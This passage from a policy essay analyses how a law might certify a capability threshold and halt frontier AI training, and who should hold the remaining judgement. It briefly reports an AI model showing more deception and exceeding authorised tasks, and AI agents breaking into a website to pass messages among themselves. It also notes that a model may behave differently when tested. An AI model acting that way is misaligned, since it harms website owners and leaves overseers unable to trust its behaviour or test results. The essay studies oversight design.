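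The obvious objection is that this at least doubles the testing. The second team also wouldn't know the first score, but might still recognise the model. Blind repeats of this kind do not yet appear to have a track record in frontier AI testing, and the Gujarat result is only indirect support, because an AI model, unlike a chimney, might behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

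### When events do not fit the plan

No plan will cover everything. Anthropic and its testing partner had no rule to follow when they discovered, months later, that their supposedly isolated test machines were connected to the internet. If a tester finds such a fault after two of three runs, sticking to the plan would mean counting runs that the tester knows are bad.

Researchers who pre-register handle this by disclosing deviations. In the physics study, the rule was that if a criterion proved flawed, the researchers would leave the registered plan unedited as the record for experiments already run under it. *Frontier Lag* lists its departures from its registered plan. The timestamp it cites predates the preprint, but a halt would need one that predates the first run. Disclosure is usually enough in research because readers can discount a result they don't trust, but a certifier has to decide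 whether training stops.

A halt law could require the tester to log the fault and the proposed repair before opening the affected scores. The referee, who also hasn't seen the scores, would approve or reject the repair, and the report would give the result both with and without it. If someone had already seen the scores, only a fresh test by the second team should count. Otherwise a company could claim a fault whenever its model reached 60. One approved deviation in a test is normal, but 15 probably mean the plan was bad.

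A more serious weakness is that a tester can explore first and register afterwards. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can always lie about their earlier attempts, but argues that a written record makes the lie riskier. Tests of halts can be better protected, because the tester needs somebody else's permission to use the model. The registry could release the checkpoint only after receiving the plan, and a third party could log every run. Neither measure stops the developer from testing its own model in private, so the developer shouldn't be able to choose the settings once it has the model.

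The supply of skilled people is probably the hardest limit. Khan notes that the certified assessors and many of the evaluation methods that OpenAI's plan depends on do not exist yet. A strict division needs five groups plus a second testing team, and many of the best candidates have worked for a developer or would like to. Longer waiting periods between jobs would make candidates more independent but leave fewer of them. Khan suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, a government-run service might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. If staff were short, I would combine the writing and running roles first, and keep the certifier and the appeal body separate unless there were almost no alternative.

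Secrecy also stops outsiders from spotting errors in answer keys, as probably happened with FrontierMath. A few cleared reviewers from outside the testing bodies could check the tasks before the fingerprint goes to the registry, and the maintainers could publish each version when they retire it. Publication would come too late for a model already under a halt, but it would show whether the maintainers can be trusted with the next version. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* reports that NIST has begun offering independent evaluations on blind datasets, which should give at least one public body some practice with secret tests.

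Finally, dividing the work takes time. Suppose approving the plan takes a week, running the test two, scoring one, the repeat two and certification one. Done in sequence, these steps take seven weeks, during which the model in the running example would gain about 40 points. Registering the plan before the model exists and having both teams run the test at the same time cuts the delay to four weeks, or about 23 points, which is still far too much if training continues. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that researchers in high-risk areas register their plans with an authority, and suggests automating the review to keep it fast. A computer could also check a test plan for missing entries within minutes, but the test would still take weeks.

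A provisional pause would cover the rest. Training would stop as soon as the automatic checker scored either team's first run at 60 or higher, before the panel reviewed any doubtful answers. The pause would need a fixed end, perhaps after four weeks, so that the testers couldn't turn it into a halt by working slowly. But a fixed end gives the company a reason to slow them down. Khan found a similar weakness in OpenAI's plan, which lets a developer release its model if the government's evaluation isn't finished by the deadline, so the requirement holds only if the evaluator has enough staff to finish in time. The pause should therefore lengthen by one day for each day the company is late in supplying the weights, the logs or answers to the testers' questions.

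## Who should hold the judgement that remains

However carefully a law divides the duties, some judgement remains, and the people who exercise it have to work for some organisation. The main candidates are the developer, outside evaluators, a national regulator, a court and an international agency. They differ in how well they understand the models, how much they can see, how fast they can act, who can put pressure on them and who can hold them to account.

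### Developers

A developer knows its own models best and can stop one without anyone's permission. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. An outside certifier probably could not have acted sooner, since OpenAI had the results first and needed no order to stop.

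But this halt applied to a release, not to training, and OpenAI had written the standards itself. A company that decides what to halt can also choose something that barely affects it. Lifland estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

The companies' frameworks keep the final decision inside the company. Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had reached a capability threshold. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and made recommendations, which the company's leaders could accept or reject, and a board committee oversaw the process. Google DeepMind's framework left approval to an internal governance body.

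Those three are among the better documented. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 company frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Most of the frameworks left unclear who had the final say or a veto, and applied phrases such as "may consider" even to pausing development. Anthropic scored 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Several companies also measured risk relative to competitors, so one company lowering its standards could give others a reason to lower theirs. The scores cover what companies wrote down, and actual practice may be better or worse.

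The main objection to having the developer act as certifier is its conflict of interest, which also affects what it tells outsiders. In May 2026 OpenAI agents broke into a German website and turned it into a message board for one another. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew about this weeks before the public did. In mid-September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups urged the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards, and called for mandatory, independent audits.

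A halt law can still give developers a useful role without letting a company decide that its own model is below 60%. It can leave developers free to stop earlier than the law requires, and make them report any result near the threshold.

### Outside and embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company but for somebody else, with roughly an employee's access. This is a promising way to get a developer's knowledge without its incentives. Someone who reads internal messages and sees each checkpoint can notice when engineers choose a weak test setup, which a visitor with a week's remote access might miss. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, after committing to do so on its own. Schiff wants a law to require such monitors at every company (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

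Without a law, the company decides how long the access lasts. It also employs the people the evaluators have to talk to, which became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

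The three dispute this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said talking to METR was his job. One of the three believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. In a letter, they also said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

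The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. On either account, though, OpenAI wrote the rules on what its staff could tell an evaluator and decided whether staff had broken those rules. A law that relies on embedded evaluators would have to specify what employees may tell them and protect employees who share that information.

Outside auditing is about to expand quickly. In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the government task force overseeing the accord has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, lists six companies that agreed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for the companies' internal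 controls are not due until 31 January, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

Illinois has gone further on audits. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws, which centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. An annual audit can show whether a company follows its procedures, but it is far too infrequent to certify a threshold. At the running example's pace of 25 points a month, a model that scored 35 at one audit would reach 60 after one month and 85 after two, ten months before the next audit.

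The law also determines how accountable evaluators are. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July 2026, would require an evaluator to hold a federal licence as an independent verification organisation, and to show its independence from the AI industry to get one. It would lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer had failed to act. This would give an evaluator a strong reason to write down its doubts. It might also lead evaluators to report every conceivable fault, leaving a certifier to work out which ones mattered.

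Evaluators who work inside a company are therefore well placed to run tests and raise an alarm, but less suited to certifying, because they see the same engineers every day and depend on their cooperation. Who assigns and pays them also matters a great deal, as the Gujarat experiment showed.

### A national regulator

A regulator can demand access by law, and it answers to elected politicians. Three bills before the US Congress would each create such a regulator inside the Commerce Department. The bills differ over who runs the tests and what happens if officials do nothing.

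Hashim and colleagues compare three bills. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised since July, relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses such organisations, but would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

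On 19 November, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs published an outline of the SAFE AI Act by Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The discussion draft that followed in early December is the same proposal as bill text.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a model | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
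| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Commerce Department | The model goes ahead |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by withholding approval | The release waits |
| SAFE AI (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | A model that meets the standards goes ahead |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The model goes ahead |

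In each of these, an official or judge looks at the evidence and then decides, so none is a self-executing halt. MONITOR comes closest in effect, because the release stops without anyone ordering it. A short-staffed regulator would therefore hold up models under MONITOR and let them through under FRONTIER, even if the same people read the same test results.

The July text of FRONTIER leaves much to the developer before any official gets involved. The company would choose the risk thresholds, assess whether its model had crossed them and review the results before deciding whether to use or release it. A third party would assess the risk of exceeding the thresholds, and a verification organisation would review the whole framework, though only at developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Commerce Department's power to suspend a model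 comes at the end of that process. The Foundation for American Innovation describes this power as covering both development and deployment.

The same text would let a Commerce official raise but not lower the computing threshold that defines a frontier model, currently 10²⁶ operations. The official is supposed to consider algorithms becoming more efficient, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But an official who thought smaller models had become dangerous would have to wait for Congress to change the law.

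The SAFE AI bill would give the regulator much more discretion. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing frontier models, and could require companies to maintain human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, which means mid-2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

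The EU's AI Act gives officials a narrower task. The developer of a model above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It can argue that the model does not pose the systemic risk the Act presumes, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Developers above the threshold thus have to persuade the Commission, and officials spend their time on the exceptions. This works tolerably because the presumption leads to duties such as testing and reporting. If it led to a halt, every developer would try to rebut it, and the regulator would again have to hear claims that each model is harmless.

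The most serious objection to a national regulator is that it would be exposed to political pressure. In the summer of 2026 the US government imposed export controls that shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's account that officials and company executives settled the matter in a "whirlwind series of phone calls". Nobody could have checked that decision against a published standard. The official running FRONTIER's scheme would be appointed by the Commerce Secretary and exposed to the same pressure. Under *Bowsher v. Synar*, Congress can't solve this by making the official answer to Congress. It could instead give the official a fixed term and require every finding to be published, though a president would still choose who gets the job.

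### Courts

Anthropic proposed that a judge decide whether to suspend a model, to guard against arbitrary decisions by officials. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department, but no other federal agency, could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to suspend the model. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, and threaten more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

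Federal judges are better protected from political pressure than any other holder on the list. A court ruling also has advantages over a decision made by telephone, because judges hear both sides and explain their decisions, and a company that loses can appeal.

However, the draft made a halt difficult to get. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. A judge with no training in AI would have to choose between two expert accounts of what a model might do, and consider how the order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model alone.

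Requiring two separate decisions also changes which mistakes are likely. Suppose the department and the judge would each act correctly on a dangerous model 90% of the time, and each wrongly act against a safe one 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, the chance that both acted on a dangerous model would be

0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

and the chance that both acted against a safe one would be only 1%. The draft would thus have nearly doubled the share of dangerous models that escape, from 10% to 19%, in return for cutting needless halts from 10% to 1%. In practice a judge relies on much of the same evidence as the department, so both changes would be smaller. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to stop a safe one, and the people who drafted this bill had more to lose from a needless halt.

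The 72-hour limit starts only when the evaluators complete their assessment, so they can delay reporting by ordering one more test. Evaluators could also certify themselves, with no licence or federal standards. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

Anthropic described the draft as sensible policies it had been advocating since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would revise it. Hashim also credits the draft with better company security provisions than FRONTIER's, and with ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research.

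By the end of November, Amodei's public position had moved some way from the draft. He wanted the government to be able to block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk, under "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In remarks quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also wanted federal law to be mainly a floor that states could exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but thinks liability isn't enough on its own.

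That is surely right for the worst cases, because a court can award damages only after the harm has happened, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Courts can do more good by hearing appeals against a halt that is already in force.

### An international agency

No national regulator or court can stop a developer in another country. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The best argument for an international agency is that if the same limit binds everyone, a government can halt its own companies without losing the lead to a rival.

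MIRI's draft treaty would create such an agency, the ISIA. The treaty's central rule bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which leaves a tester little to judge. *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It would also ban further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. A country that discovered a run above that limit would have to stop it and could resume it only with the ISIA's approval.

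The agency would have wide discretion over runs below the size that is banned. A country must report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance, and if the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead. But the agency can extend its deadline as often as it likes, subject to appeal to its own director or Executive Council. It can also pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", until it considers them safe. The draft doesn't define "worrisome", so the inspectors would have discretion over both starting and ending a pause, similar to the power to lift the halt in the sample clause.

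Exceptions to the ban, for uses such as medical technology, need a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council and must be for activities that the agency's head considers safe. Decisions about who joins the council therefore affect how strict the ban will be. Scher and colleagues envisage the United States and China as its first members. Both would have to agree to an exception, so each would have a veto. If a third country joined, any two could outvote the other, and China or the United States could lose a vote on whether its rival may train a larger model. With five members, an exception would need four votes, so any two members could block it.

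The agency's own officials would run the tests, at its facilities or at monitored computing centres. Article XIII of *If Anyone Builds It* lets the agency choose the methods and update them, and the results help to show whether the treaty's limits need changing. Member governments may learn which tests the agency ran and get a summary of the results. Keeping models and methods confidential makes sense between rivals, but a government told to stop a run might be unable to check the reason. The agency's technical staff could also change the supposedly fixed computing thresholds, through a procedure in another article.

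Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for the agreement, and that it could create some openings for authoritarian control. It would also restrict research and confine large groups of chips to monitored sites. An international agency might hold the judgement in the future, but not yet. A national law can still prepare for such an agency by using measures that foreign inspectors could check, such as counts of computation.

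### Giving the steps to different holders

| Holder | Expertise | Access | Independence | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Highest | Complete | Lowest | Hours or days | To its board and investors |
| Embedded evaluators | High, but few people have it | Close to an employee's, while it lasts | Depends on who can remove them | Days | To a licensing body, if there is one |
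| National regulator | Limited by staffing | By legal order | From companies more than from politicians | Days in an emergency, months for new rules | To elected leaders and the courts |
| Court | Law, not AI testing | What the parties bring | Highest | Weeks or months | Published reasons and appeals |
| International agency | Has yet to be built | Set by treaty | From companies and most single countries | A month or more for approvals | To governments, far from voters |

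The entries are rough, but no row is good in every column, and the rows have different weaknesses, which is a reason to split the steps among several bodies. Licensed evaluators could run the tests, and a second team could repeat them. The regulator would publish the definitions and test versions, and a separate official within it, with a fixed term and a deadline, would certify the result. A court would hear appeals after the halt had begun. The legislature would keep control of the threshold, because it determines how much risk the public accepts.

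SAFE AI instead puts the standards, the testing and the power to block in one department. This should be quicker, and it would be clear who was to blame for a failure. When the work is spread across several bodies, evaluators can say the regulator never responded while the regulator waits for another report. But under SAFE AI, a president who wanted a particular finding would need to influence only one department. With so few developers, a single corrupted finding could affect a large part of the industry, so spreading the work seems worth the delay as long as one named person has to sign or refuse by a set date.

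Embedded evaluators might also have a limited power to pause training for seven days when they see a score over the threshold. A week corresponds to about six points in the running example, which could be most of the gap between a doubtful result and a clear one. But engineers may stop talking freely to someone who can shut down their work. Having the automatic checker trigger a provisional pause avoids this problem, because the evaluator only reports the score and makes no decision that the engineers could resent or the company could lobby against.

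### Open or confined discretion

All of this assumes that a law should confine judgement as far as it can. Some people would rather have experts consider all the evidence and decide. Lifland and colleagues, for example, would ideally use independent estimates of the risk each company creates. METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol also worked this way in practice, because it relied on trends and other evidence after the main measurement broke down.

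One good argument for open discretion is that drafters cannot list every danger. Nobody writing a capability threshold in 2025 would have thought to include agents taking over a website to leave messages for one another. An official with a general power could respond to that within days, while the sample clause would not trigger a halt unless the model also solved 60 tasks. Lifland thinks contested judgement calls look unavoidable given the present science of risk assessment. He sees many problems with letting a government make them, but prefers that to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

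Like testers, though, experts who assess risk need a decision rule. Suppose a law halts any model with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and five experts put the chance at 0.2%, 0.5%, 0.8%, 2% and 10%. Training continues if the rule uses the median, 0.8%, but stops if it uses the mean, 2.7%. Whoever chooses between the median and the mean, or chooses the experts, has as much influence as someone who picks a test harness, and inspectors have no log of the choice to read.

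Open standards can also hide a decision about values inside a technical one. The July text of FRONTIER calls risk mitigation acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Imagine a model with expected benefits of $200 billion and some chance of killing a million people. US agencies value a life saved at roughly $13 million when they weigh regulations, which makes a million deaths equivalent to $13 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk as long as the chance is below

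$200 billion ÷ $13 trillion ≈ 1.5%

An assessor who applied the definition this way would have to accept a 1% chance of a million deaths. Another assessor might reasonably refuse to treat mass death as a sum of individual ones. Technical skill doesn't help to choose between these views, and a licensed verification company is an odd body to make that choice. Experts can estimate the probability, but elected lawmakers should set the acceptable level. Lawmakers have mostly avoided naming one, and so have companies. All 12 companies in SaferAI's review scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

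One compromise is to allow discretion to order a halt but not to waive one. Once the certifier finds that a model has crossed the threshold, nobody could waive the halt on the grounds that the model seemed harmless or its developer seemed careful. Below the threshold, the regulator could still order a temporary halt for a danger that the test doesn't cover. The rule would therefore stay automatic where lobbying would be heaviest.

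A government could use the second power against a company it disliked. To limit that risk, an emergency order could lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it, and the regulator would have to publish the danger it had in mind, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. A hostile government could still issue one 14-day order after another, so the law should bar repeat orders based on the same evidence. Someone would then have to decide whether the evidence was new, and a judge is better placed to decide that than to assess how dangerous the model is.
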